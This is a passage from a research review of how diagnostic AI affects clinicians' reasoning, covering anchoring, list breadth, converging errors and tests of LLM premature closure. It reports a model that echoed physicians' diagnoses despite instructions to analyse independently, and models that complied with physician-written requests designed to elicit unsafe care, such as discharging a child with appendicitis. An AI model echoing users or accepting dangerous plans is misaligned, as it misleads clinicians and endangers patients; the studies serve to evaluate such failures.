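The model's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's input. But the researcher who ran the sessions noticed that its analyses in the AI-second group seemed to resemble what the physicians had just pasted in. To check whether the model had followed its instructions, Everett and colleagues sampled 58 encounters after the trial, 29 from each group, covering two of the vignettes. They compared the AI-second physicians' initial diagnoses with the model's output in both groups.

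In 48% of the AI-second cases, the model's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the model had not seen any physician's answer. For next steps, the rates of complete overlap were 52% and 24%, respectively. The sample is small, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the transcripts, and they used another model, GPT-4o, to decide which phrases matched. But the difference for diagnoses is 14 cases against one, which is hard to attribute to chance and indicates that the model was repeating the physicians' diagnoses.

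The model offered five diagnoses, so when three of them were the physician's own, only two could be new. Echoing also makes the AI's agreement weaker evidence that the physician is right. For example, a doctor might be right about 80 of 100 patients. An AI that has not seen her answers might agree with her on 64 of those 80 and make the same mistake on 2 of the other 20. She would then be right in 64 of the 66 cases where they agree, or 97%, compared with 80% overall.

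If the AI reads her answers first and copies them half the time, it agrees with her on 72 of the 80 patients she gets right and 11 of the 20 she gets wrong. When they agree, she is right in 72 of 83 cases, or 87%, only slightly better than the 80% she managed alone. The AI disagrees with only 9 of her 20 mistakes, compared with 18 if it hadn't seen her answers. If she still treats its agreement as an independent second opinion, she will be too confident, and in the 11 cases where both are wrong, it will falsely confirm her mistake.

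It is unclear whether that happened in the trial. In the AI-second group, 97% said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential, but so did 96% of the AI-first group.

A fairly easy fix for this problem is to send the model the case without the clinician's answer and let it compare the two answers only afterwards. Six physicians in the AI-second group departed from the instructions, and some of them accidentally did this by pasting in only the vignette. The researchers counted this as a breach of procedure, although it would have given the physician a more independent opinion than the procedure did.

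### Evidence from before language models

Research on the timing of AI advice predates LLMs. Fogliato and colleagues worked with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and judged whether each of 33 findings was present. An image-recognition AI gave its confidence in every finding and flagged in red those at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own judgments before seeing it and could then revise them.

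Radiologists' final judgements matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and on 89% when they first committed to their own judgement. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. Of the findings the AI flagged, radiologists reported 71% when they saw its output immediately and 65% when they committed first. Most of this difference came from findings that needed no urgent care. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

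To see whether the extra agreement with the AI helped, Fogliato and colleagues looked at findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the reference answer is most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output immediately were 96% accurate, compared with 94% for those who gave their own answer first. When the AI was wrong, they were 62% and 66% accurate, respectively. Answering first lowered agreement with both right and wrong advice. These differences are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists, with standard errors of up to 4 percentage points.

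The radiologists who committed first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's output. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. Both groups wanted a colleague's opinion about equally often, on roughly 1% of findings, but in different situations. When radiologists agreed with the AI that a flagged finding was present, those who had committed first were more likely to want a second opinion (3% against 1%). When they disagreed with the AI, those who had seen its output from the start were more likely to want one. For example, when radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start said they would ask a colleague in 22% of cases, against 9% for those who had committed first. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few people may account for much of this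 difference. The lower rate would be expected if people defend an answer they have committed to, but that does not explain why the same radiologists were more likely to ask when the AI agreed with them.

The physicians in the GPT-4 trial were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists. In the AI-second group, 14 physicians exchanged no messages with the model beyond the required input, but all 14 still changed something after reading its analysis. A written critique may be more persuasive than a red flag, and physicians working from a vignette may feel less confident than radiologists doing their usual work.

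Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, ran a larger experiment with an older kind of software, which matches symptoms to a list of possible diagnoses. They gave 297 general practitioners (GPs) nine simulated patients and let them ask questions about each one. One group had no help. An early group saw a list of suggested diagnoses before asking anything. A late group gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw which diagnoses their questions had not ruled out.

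GPs without help were correct 63% of the time, those with the early list 69%, and those with the late list 65%. Only the early list significantly improved accuracy over no help. Kostopoulou and colleagues had expected this because, by the time a late list appears, a doctor pursuing her first ideas may not have asked the question that would have made the list's suggestions look plausible.

This result does not transfer neatly to LLMs. The early lists had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the correct one. Such a list doesn't favor any diagnosis, whereas an LLM usually ranks a few and argues for the first. The experiment therefore supports showing doctors a wide range of possibilities early, but provides little evidence about showing them an answer early. In a follow-up without a late group, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) had 34 GPs use an early-suggestion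 tool with actors as patients (*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*). Accuracy improved, with no measurable change in the tests they ordered or the length of the consultation.

A third experiment found no advantage for either order. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, tested Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses. According to a summary by Mershon (2022), they randomly assigned 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 senior physicians in Canada to use it early or late. Patient Safety Learning's summary (2021) reports that participants considered more diagnoses and were more likely to be right when they used Isabel at either point.

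In an earlier study of the same program, *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 participants wrote down their diagnoses, tests and treatments before consulting Isabel. After consulting it, they added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 case episodes and never deleted one. But even though they had committed to a plan first, they removed important tests in 44 episodes, 64 tests in all. The study had no group that reconsidered its plans unaided, so it cannot show how many of those deletions the software caused.

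### Harmful changes after committing

A clinician who commits to a diagnosis first can still abandon a good diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked their diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26, and the weakest students gained most. The students who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but could not reliably tell whether the change was for the better.

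All of the students committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the experiment cannot show whether more of them would have erred if the AI had answered first. It does show that writing down an answer first is weak protection for beginners, since more than a quarter of the students whose accuracy changed became less accurate.

What happens at the moment of revision seems to matter as well. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians in China diagnose ten vignettes, each time recording an answer before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. The four groups of 24 differed only in what the researchers told them about responsibility. Their first answers were about equally accurate, but their final ones were not:

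| What physicians read about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 60% |
| Physician and AI developers share responsibility equally | 50% |
| A reminder of responsibility appears when physician and AI disagree | 72% |

Physicians in the last two groups revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two, yet one group ended with the highest accuracy and the other with the lowest, so frequent revision is neither good nor bad in itself. The shared-responsibility group scored 9.6 points below the control group, a difference that could be chance (*P* = .07). The evidence for the 12.5-point gain from the reminder is stronger. Liu and Wu did not enter the trial in a clinical trial registry until afterwards, though they had registered their plan on another site before collecting data, and the journal's editor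 advises caution.

Their procedure also did not guard against premature closure when the physician and the AI agreed. The software asked her to reconsider only if the two diagnoses differed. Otherwise she went straight to the next case, so nobody revisited a wrong answer that both had given.

### A claim of no anchoring

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DIAGLINK* that a well-designed tool can show its answer at once without anchoring the clinician. Their system, DiagLink, combines an LLM with a medical knowledge graph, a database that links diseases, symptoms and drugs. It interviews the patient and then shows the physician three candidate diagnoses with the supporting evidence. To test for anchoring, the researchers also built a version that hid its predictions until the physician had confirmed a diagnosis.

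Twelve physicians used DiagLink to diagnose 12 simulated patients. When they saw its predictions immediately, their top diagnosis was correct in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 10 when the predictions came later. Either way, the correct diagnosis was among their top three in 11 cases. The two versions did not differ significantly (*P* = 1.00), and Zhou and colleagues conclude that DiagLink has no noticeable anchoring effect.

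The test had little chance of finding a significant difference. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases that physicians got right with one version and wrong with the other, and checks whether they favor one version more than chance would explain. If there are five such cases and all favor the same version, *P* = 0.06, so significance requires at least six. Physicians were right in 10 of 12 cases when the predictions came later. Even if showing the predictions at once had reduced that to 5, the difference would not have been significant. Different physicians also saw each patient under the two versions, which adds noise.

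Accuracy is a poor measure of anchoring, since a physician who anchors on a correct suggestion gets the case right. It would be more informative to compare how closely physicians' lists matched DiagLink's when they saw its predictions early with how closely they matched when they saw them late. Zhou and colleagues describe one such match, in the case where a physician using DiagLink missed the correct diagnosis. The patient's lung scarring came from nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic whose name she could not remember. DiagLink suggested three other causes of scarring, and the physician submitted the same three.

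The physician might have chosen them without help, because the drug's name was missing. DiagLink had recommended finding out which antibiotic it was. The physicians also rated their trust in DiagLink's correct suggestions at an average of 81 out of 100 and in its incorrect ones at 30, so they were not accepting everything. The claim of no anchoring could be true, but 12 cases are far too few to establish it.

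### Whether clinicians should commit first

The radiology figures allow a rough estimate of when committing first pays. It cost 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when the AI was wrong. If the AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, the two balance when

2 × (1 − *e*) = 4 × *e*, or *e* = 1/3.

On these numbers, committing first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and the veterinary AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The estimate is crude because the 2 and the 4 are uncertain, but it shows why a procedure that protects against bad advice can lower overall accuracy when most advice is good.

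Accuracy scores, however, treat a missed clot like any other mistake. If committing first mainly kept clinicians from forgetting dangerous diagnoses, it could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable AI. The radiology study showed no sign of this benefit, as radiologists missed 14% of critical findings when they saw the AI's output at once and 15% when they committed first. Nobody has yet settled the question for physicians using an LLM by testing both orders and checking whether the dangerous diagnosis stays on the final list.

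Committing first also takes some time, though perhaps not much. In the GPT-4 trial, the AI-second group spent 57 seconds longer on each case, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. The veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order. However, they judged the AI helpful for only 17% of images when it came second, compared with 36% when it came first, and busy clinicians may stop opening a tool that seems useless.

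The experiments therefore support having the clinician commit first, but only to produce a list of diagnoses that the AI has not influenced and to let her or a researcher see what changed afterwards. They do not show that this prevents narrowing or makes the final diagnosis more accurate, and the GPT-4 and GP experiments slightly suggest the opposite. If a clinic adopts this order anyway, for example for complaints that could hide something dangerous, the AI should receive the case without the clinician's answer. Liu and Wu's result suggests adding a prompt when the two disagree. A shared answer also needs checking, and a simple way is to ask which dangerous diagnosis neither has ruled out.

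## Experiments that count the options clinicians consider

The most direct way to test whether AI narrows the options clinicians consider is to ask them for every diagnosis they are considering, with and without AI, and count the entries. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, using 302 published case reports. The median list had six diagnoses without help, seven with internet search and eight with an LLM.

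### Longer lists in difficult cases

The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which an expert works through a difficult case. Twenty US internists, with a median of nine years' experience, each read about 30 of them. For each case, they first listed three to ten diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using search engines and medical references. Two internists read each case, and one of them, chosen at random, also had AMIE, a Google LLM tuned for diagnosis, when revising.

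| | No help | Search | AMIE | AMIE without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of list | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 34% | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 16% | 24% | 25% | 29% |

AMIE's advantage over search came almost entirely from diagnoses ranked below first on the list. Scoring only the top diagnosis would have given 25% with AMIE and 24% with search, making the two kinds of help look equally good.

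Longer lists are no improvement if the new entries are far-fetched, so specialists who had the full case reports rated every list. They did not know that some of the lists involved AI. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the lists written with AMIE averaged 4.06, compared with 3.80 for search and 3.74 for no help. The specialists also rated comprehensiveness, using their own list as the standard. They gave the top rating, for a list with all the reasonable candidates, significantly more often to internists with AMIE than to those with search or no help. (The paper gives the same test statistic, 185.8, for both comparisons, so at least one of the figures may be a slip.)

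The clearest sign of narrowing would be a doctor removing the correct diagnosis from their list. This happened in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search, or roughly one in eight and one in nine of the lists that originally contained the correct diagnosis. Doctors evidently discard some correct diagnoses whenever they reconsider a case, and AMIE hardly changed the rate. AMIE did increase additions, with the correct diagnosis appearing for the first time in 73 cases, compared with 37 with search. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because the AMIE group's unaided lists were worse (29% contained the correct diagnosis, against 37% in the search group) and so had more room to improve.

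Several features of the experiment favoured long lists. The suggested opening question asked AMIE for the ten most likely diagnoses, so the internists saw more candidates than most of them had written. A tool that displays a single answer might have a different effect. The cases were rare or confusing enough to be published, so a wide search was useful, and the internists did not have to order tests for anything they listed. They had also written their own lists before using AMIE and, in interviews, described staying close to them, so the experiment cannot show what they would have written if they had seen AMIE's suggestions first.

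Internists with AMIE listed more diagnoses but used fewer outside sources. They were free to use other tools alongside AMIE but did so in less than 5% of tasks. In the search group, internists used the medical reference UpToDate in 34% of tasks, Google in 30% and PubMed in 22%.

Lam and colleagues reported a similar result in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Resident physicians diagnosed 35 newer cases from the same hospital series, then revised their answers after seeing a ranked list from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models on those cases. Their revised lists were slightly longer and more often included the correct diagnosis, but its rank stayed about the same. The study compared the residents' first answers with their second, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the case again. Reconsidering with ordinary resources seems to have helped McDuff's search group,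 though less than AMIE did.

### Lists with a fixed number of places

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 US physicians for their top three diagnoses in each of up to six vignettes. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The answer sheet had no room for a fourth diagnosis, so the experiment could not detect whether GPT-4 led physicians to consider more than three.

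The trial found no clear benefit from GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, while the evidence for and against it could earn four, so the alternative diagnoses accounted for only a small part of the score. On the 19-point scale that Everett and colleagues later used with the same vignettes, one more plausible diagnosis in every case would add about 5 percentage points, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The overall result is therefore compatible with GPT-4 having made the physicians' alternatives somewhat better, somewhat worse or no different.

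Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have anchored on their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

Even when every list has the same length, researchers can measure breadth by counting the different diseases a person names across many cases. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, asked physicians for exactly four diagnoses in each of 82 difficult endocrinology cases, or 328 diagnoses per physician. Residents named 148 different diseases on average, junior specialists 198 and the one senior specialist 209. PULSE, the researchers' LLM-based system, named 270. Residents apparently named the same familiar diseases in many of the cases.

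Those counts describe work without AI. Unaided residents included the correct diagnosis in their list of four in 31% of cases, while three other residents who had PULSE's output beside the case included it in 72% to 76%. The difference is too large to attribute to a few able residents, and it cannot come from longer lists, so PULSE must have supplied diseases that the residents would not have named. Huang and colleagues give examples that unaided residents left off their lists, including thyroid lymphoma and Liddle syndrome, an inherited cause of high blood pressure.

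A gap in knowledge also seems to explain the result of a 2026 trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis, and none of those without it did. If students would not have thought of the disease on their own, the LLM's suggestion gave them another diagnosis to consider rather than narrowing their options.

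Diagnostic accuracy generally appears to rise with AI. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with LLMs did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic outcomes, although the effects varied widely and the risk of biased or selective publication was substantial. But average accuracy can rise while lists of possible diagnoses get longer, as in McDuff's experiment, or shorter, if doctors replace three mediocre guesses with one good one.

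### Where radiologists look

Clinicians reading X-rays rarely write down the possibilities they consider. The closest equivalent is how much of the image they examine, which researchers can measure with eye tracking. Computer-aided detection software draws boxes around suspicious spots, which may lead readers to look at the boxes and neglect the rest of the image.

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot study with three radiologists. Each read 180 chest X-rays with boxes marking possible lesions, then read the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to imitate software that finds 80% of lesions and leaves 80% of healthy images unmarked.

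On the 96 images where a box correctly marked the lesion, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes than without. Their gaze also passed over 10.5 percentage points more of the lung, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, the opposite of what one would expect if a mark ended the search. However, all three read the images with boxes first, when the task and the software were new to them, and that alone could have made them slower and more thorough.

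The more worrying images are those with a lesion that the software has missed. There were 12 with no box at all, and the radiologists reacted to them very differently:

| | Typical share of lung viewed, without → with boxes | Unmarked lesions judged correctly, without → with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 68% → 86% | 7 → 8 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 47% → 53% | 8 → 2 of 12 |
| Radiologist 3 | 62% → 74% | 5 → 7 of 12 |

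The shares of lung viewed come from the correctly marked images. In the session with boxes, Radiologist 2 missed six lesions that the same reader found in the session without them. This reader also viewed the least of the lung in both sessions and went along with the software on 95% of all images, compared with 71% and 77% for the other two. Together the three judged 20 of 36 correctly without boxes and 17 with them, so an average would have shown a small decline and hidden Radiologist 2's much larger one. The study had too few readers and images to show how common such readers are.

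Searching less does not always lower accuracy. Matsumoto and colleagues describe a multicentre mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI looked longer at the lesions and covered less of the breast, yet their diagnoses became more accurate on average. Whether this narrower search is safe depends on what the AI fails to mark, since a second, unmarked tumour would lie in the tissue that readers had stopped examining.

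### Choices of treatment

A doctor may consider fewer treatments without changing what the patient receives. Suppose the man with chest pain does have reflux. His doctor could offer tablets that suppress stomach acid, changes to his diet, a camera examination of the gullet, or a few weeks of waiting. If she would have chosen the tablets anyway, an AI recommendation for tablets doesn't change the prescription, even if she no longer considers the other three options. To detect this, researchers would have to ask her which options she had considered and which she would mention to him.

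Experiments that record only the decision, such as those by Vinas and colleagues, cannot do that. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* is closer to real practice. In this trial, 92 practising physicians answered open-ended questions about five vignettes, each based on a real patient and revealed in stages. The questions required them to weigh tests and treatments against their risks, which gave them some reason to discuss alternatives.

 

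One group of physicians used GPT-4 alongside conventional resources, and the other used conventional resources alone. According to Bokov and colleagues' summary, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. They may have scored higher because they compared more treatments or made a better case for one, and the extra time could have gone into weighing options or reading GPT-4's output.

In the older study of the Isabel program, participants removed 64 important tests from their plans after consulting it. The study shows that researchers can record such changes just by collecting a written plan before and after the advice.

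### Longer lists that look alike

Each doctor's list of possible diagnoses can get longer while the doctors' lists become more alike. Suppose three doctors see the man with chest pain. The first writes down reflux, muscle strain and a clot. The second writes reflux, gallstones and pericarditis (an inflammation around the heart), and the third writes reflux, shingles and a panic attack. Together they have listed seven different diagnoses. All three then read the same AI list of reflux, muscle strain, gallstones, esophageal spasm and a stomach ulcer, and replace their own lists with it. Each doctor now has five diagnoses instead of three, but the group as a whole is considering only those five, which don't include a clot.

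This matters because patients often see more than one doctor, and a second doctor is most useful when she thinks of something the first did not. Lam and colleagues found that giving a model several physicians' pooled lists consistently improved its accuracy, whereas giving it a single physician's list sometimes reduced its accuracy. Pooling would help little if the lists were all the same.

McDuff's experiment cannot show whether AMIE made clinicians' lists more alike, because only one internist used it on each case. Studies of simpler judgements do find that clinicians agree more when they use AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), agreement between pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 with AI, where 1 is perfect agreement. For rapid diagnoses during surgery, it rose from 0.37 to 0.62. The pathologists also became more accurate,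 which tends to increase agreement, so the increase is at least partly an improvement.

Huang and colleagues report a measure of agreement that includes shared mistakes. Five junior specialists diagnosed the endocrinology cases alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. After revision, each specialist and PULSE were either both right or both wrong on 85% to 94% of cases. For the six physicians who saw PULSE's output from the start, the range was 63% to 88%. Diagnosing alone first was therefore associated with closer agreement, the reverse of what Fogliato and colleagues found with veterinary radiologists. The two groups were small and differed in experience, so the order may not explain the difference. The measure also counts a physician and PULSE as agreeing when both are wrong but give different diagnoses.

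An experiment on lung cancer suggests the opposite. In *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 336 medical trainees in China classified nodules on 30 CT scans as benign or malignant. For each mistake a trainee made, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 people in the same group had also made it. The average was 47 people without any AI and 26 when trainees had AI while reading the scans.

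Making fewer mistakes would lower that count, but it does not explain the whole drop. Trainees without AI were wrong 32% of the time, so if their errors had been random, about 27 of the other 83 would have shared each one. With AI they were wrong 24.5% of the time, and about 20 would have shared each error by chance. The number above chance therefore fell from about 20 to about 5. Novices seem to misread the same scans, and the AI corrected many of those shared errors. As a result, a majority vote of three trainees improved on an individual by 7 points with AI and by less than 3 without it.

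Whether AI makes clinicians' errors more alike probably depends on how alike those errors were before. Experts may have more variety to lose than novices. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compared several LLMs' diagnoses with those of experts and found that experts' agreement with one another varied more than any model's agreement with them, sometimes several times as much. Doctors who replace their own lists of diagnoses with one model's would lose some of that variety.

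The diagnoses clinicians give up may be the unusual ones. *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY* gave the same cases to more than 30 LLMs and sorted the diagnoses by how many models gave them. Those shared by at least 30% of the models were mainstream conditions, while those from fewer than 10% included rare and regional diseases. This was a proof of concept without clinicians, and many of the minority answers may have been wrong, but it suggests that hospitals using one model could miss diseases that another model would have raised.

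### The case for a shorter list

If an AI is more accurate than a doctor, she may improve her list of possible diagnoses by trimming it to match the AI's. On this view, the diagnoses she drops are mostly wrong, and dropping them spares patients needless tests. Human review might even reduce accuracy, since a doctor can overrule correct advice.

AMIE included the correct diagnosis in 59% of cases, but internists using it did so in only 52%. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, against 76% for physicians who could use it. The researchers had written the model's instructions carefully, so some of that gap may come from physicians' weaker prompts. AI has outperformed physicians on real patients as well as vignettes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for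 67.1% of real emergency patients at triage, while the physicians scored 55.3% and 50%.

The argument, however, depends on accuracy being the right thing to maximise. When trainees in He's experiment used AI during the reading, their accuracy rose from 67.8% to 75.5%, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 79% to 71%. For a typical trainee who read 15 malignant and 15 benign scans, this means about 3.6 fewer false alarms and 1.2 more missed cancers, which is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is less than three times as bad as a false alarm. Trainees who had also learned with the AI beforehand did not become worse at catching cancers, so the loss is avoidable, but reporting accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

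An AI's advantage over physicians in written reasoning may not extend to considering dangerous diseases. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* describes a test on 20 virtual patients in which o1-preview, an early version of o1, earned a perfect score for written reasoning on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But the model was not meaningfully better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

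Mass General Brigham reports a similar split in a study of 21 LLMs. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at listing possible diagnoses earlier on, when doctors most need alternatives. The triage result for o1 does not contradict this, because naming the most likely diagnosis from sparse information is a different task from listing the alternatives.

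The evidence on rare diseases is mixed. Huang and colleagues say that PULSE's accuracy stayed stable as diseases became rarer, while physicians' accuracy fell. With each step to a rarer group of diseases, the odds of a correct answer fell by a statistically significant 31% for junior specialists and by a non-significant 22% for PULSE. These declines are not very different, and a real decline would have been harder to detect for PULSE because its figure rests on one answer per case, while the specialists' figure pools five people's answers. PULSE may still be the better guide to rare diseases because its accuracy was higher to begin with, but the data do not establish that rarity leaves it unaffected.

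PULSE also tended to err by favouring rare or elaborate explanations over simple ones, and cancer over harmless causes. For example, prolonged immobility can raise blood calcium, which PULSE could attribute to cancer. A doctor who cut her list down to PULSE's would then lose the simpler explanation. Each physician who had PULSE's output from the start was right in 4% to 17% of cases where PULSE was wrong, and wrong in 7% to 24% of cases where it was right. Always deferring to PULSE would have helped many of them on average, but they would have given up their own correct diagnoses in the cases where PULSE was wrong.

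## Tests of whether language models themselves settle too early

A doctor may consider few diagnoses because the model she consulted listed few. If a man with chest pain has a clot and the model's answer covers only reflux, she will find no mention of a clot however critically she reads it. Several research groups have therefore tested models without a clinician reading the output. These tests can find faults in a model's answers but cannot show how a clinician would act on those answers. Different tests also measure rather different faults, sometimes under the same name.

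### Answering when no answer is right

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) counts a response as premature closure if the model commits to an answer when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, refuse, or send the patient to urgent care.

In one study, researchers first tested five language models on multiple-choice exam questions, 500 from MedQA, which is based on US licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which comes from medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct option from half of the questions, shuffled these in with the intact ones, and told the models to pick the best option or abstain if none was appropriate. The models picked a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions, depending on the model.

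Suppose one of these questions describes the man with a clot and offers reflux, muscle strain, gallstones and shingles. A model might choose reflux because it never considered a clot. It might also have considered a clot, found it missing from the options, and chosen the nearest one, as people do in exams. Both errors count equally toward the false-answer rate, so the rate can't be used to distinguish them. Choosing the nearest option is less alarming, but it could still do harm when a doctor asks whether the pain is reflux or a strained muscle and the answer is neither.

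Handler and colleagues then used 861 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. On average, the models gave an inappropriately direct or confident answer to 30% of the questions. However, 250 of the questions included enough information for a direct answer, so answering them directly could hardly count as a failure. Excluding those questions, the rate works out to about 42% of the remaining 611.

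The models did worst on 181 questions that lacked important information but contained no sign of danger. They answered 73% to 96% of these without asking for clarification. On 180 questions that also lacked information but described a possible emergency, they failed 5% to 36% of the time. Handler and colleagues conclude that the models react to explicit signs of danger but are much less sensitive to missing information. The scoring may exaggerate the contrast, because a model failed a low-risk question by not asking for clarification but failed an urgent one by not directing the patient to care. A model that sent every alarming case to hospital and never asked a question would do very well on the urgent cases and very badly on the others.

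The last test used 191 requests that physicians had written to lure models into unsafe answers. On average, the models gave an unsafe answer 78% of the time. One request described a five-year-old with the classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. These two models accepted the user's plan even though they had not overlooked the disease.

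Handler and colleagues repeated all the tests with a safety prompt, an instruction placed before the question. On the exam questions, the models were told to abstain unless they were highly confident that an option was correct. On the open questions, they were told to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. The table shows how often each model failed, first without the safety prompt and then with it.

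| Model | MedQA questions with no correct option | HealthBench questions | Requests designed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The instruction helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions but also got fewer of the intact ones right, while the other four models lost only about one point of accuracy. The gains on HealthBench were small, perhaps because the instruction was to express uncertainty, while models had to request clarification to score on low-risk questions. The ordinary prompt also called for a "clear, direct" response, which must have encouraged the models to answer at once.

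Claude Opus 4.7 did worst of the five models on the exam questions and best on the misleading requests, so the tests do not seem to measure one general tendency. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate on HealthBench, but the main results relied on GPT-5.4 as the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, the second judge, agreed with it fairly well (0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). No physicians took the tests, so there is no human rate for comparison. Developers have also released newer models since the experiments ended in April 2026.

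A model can close prematurely in this sense even when it gives a detailed differential diagnosis. In one of the study's examples, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed differential and interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. Handler and colleagues present this as premature closure because the model had too little information. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes only briefly and put an examination by a professional first, and its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The shorter reply is probably better for a patient at home, but a doctor trying to remember the causes of tremor would find the longer list more useful.

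### Differentials scored all or nothing

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) examined the differential itself in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study of 21 LLMs. Mass General Brigham's summary of the study described the models as strong on final diagnoses and weak on the earlier steps. They ranged from older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model went through 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, three times. The vignettes unfold in stages, with questions about the differential, then the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

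Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, yet the failure rate on differential questions often exceeded 80%. Both are possible because of how answers were scored. Medical students matched each free-text answer to the manual's list of options, and an answer counted as fully correct only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right on only about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%. A final diagnosis is presumably a single disease, so this rule lowers its score much less.

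The strict rule does not explain the whole difference. Rao and colleagues also analysed accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, because the scores would be unlikely to be so high otherwise. On that measure, the models did about 21 points better on final diagnoses than on differentials. Some of that gap is expected, because a model has the test results by the time it names the final diagnosis. Physicians would find the last question easier too, but the study did not compare the models with physicians.

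Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but the failure rate cannot establish this because it combines two kinds of error. A model fails a differential question if it leaves out a clot that belongs on the list, and also if it lists the clot but adds one far-fetched disease. To show that the models' lists were too narrow, the researchers would have to count omissions separately from wrong additions.

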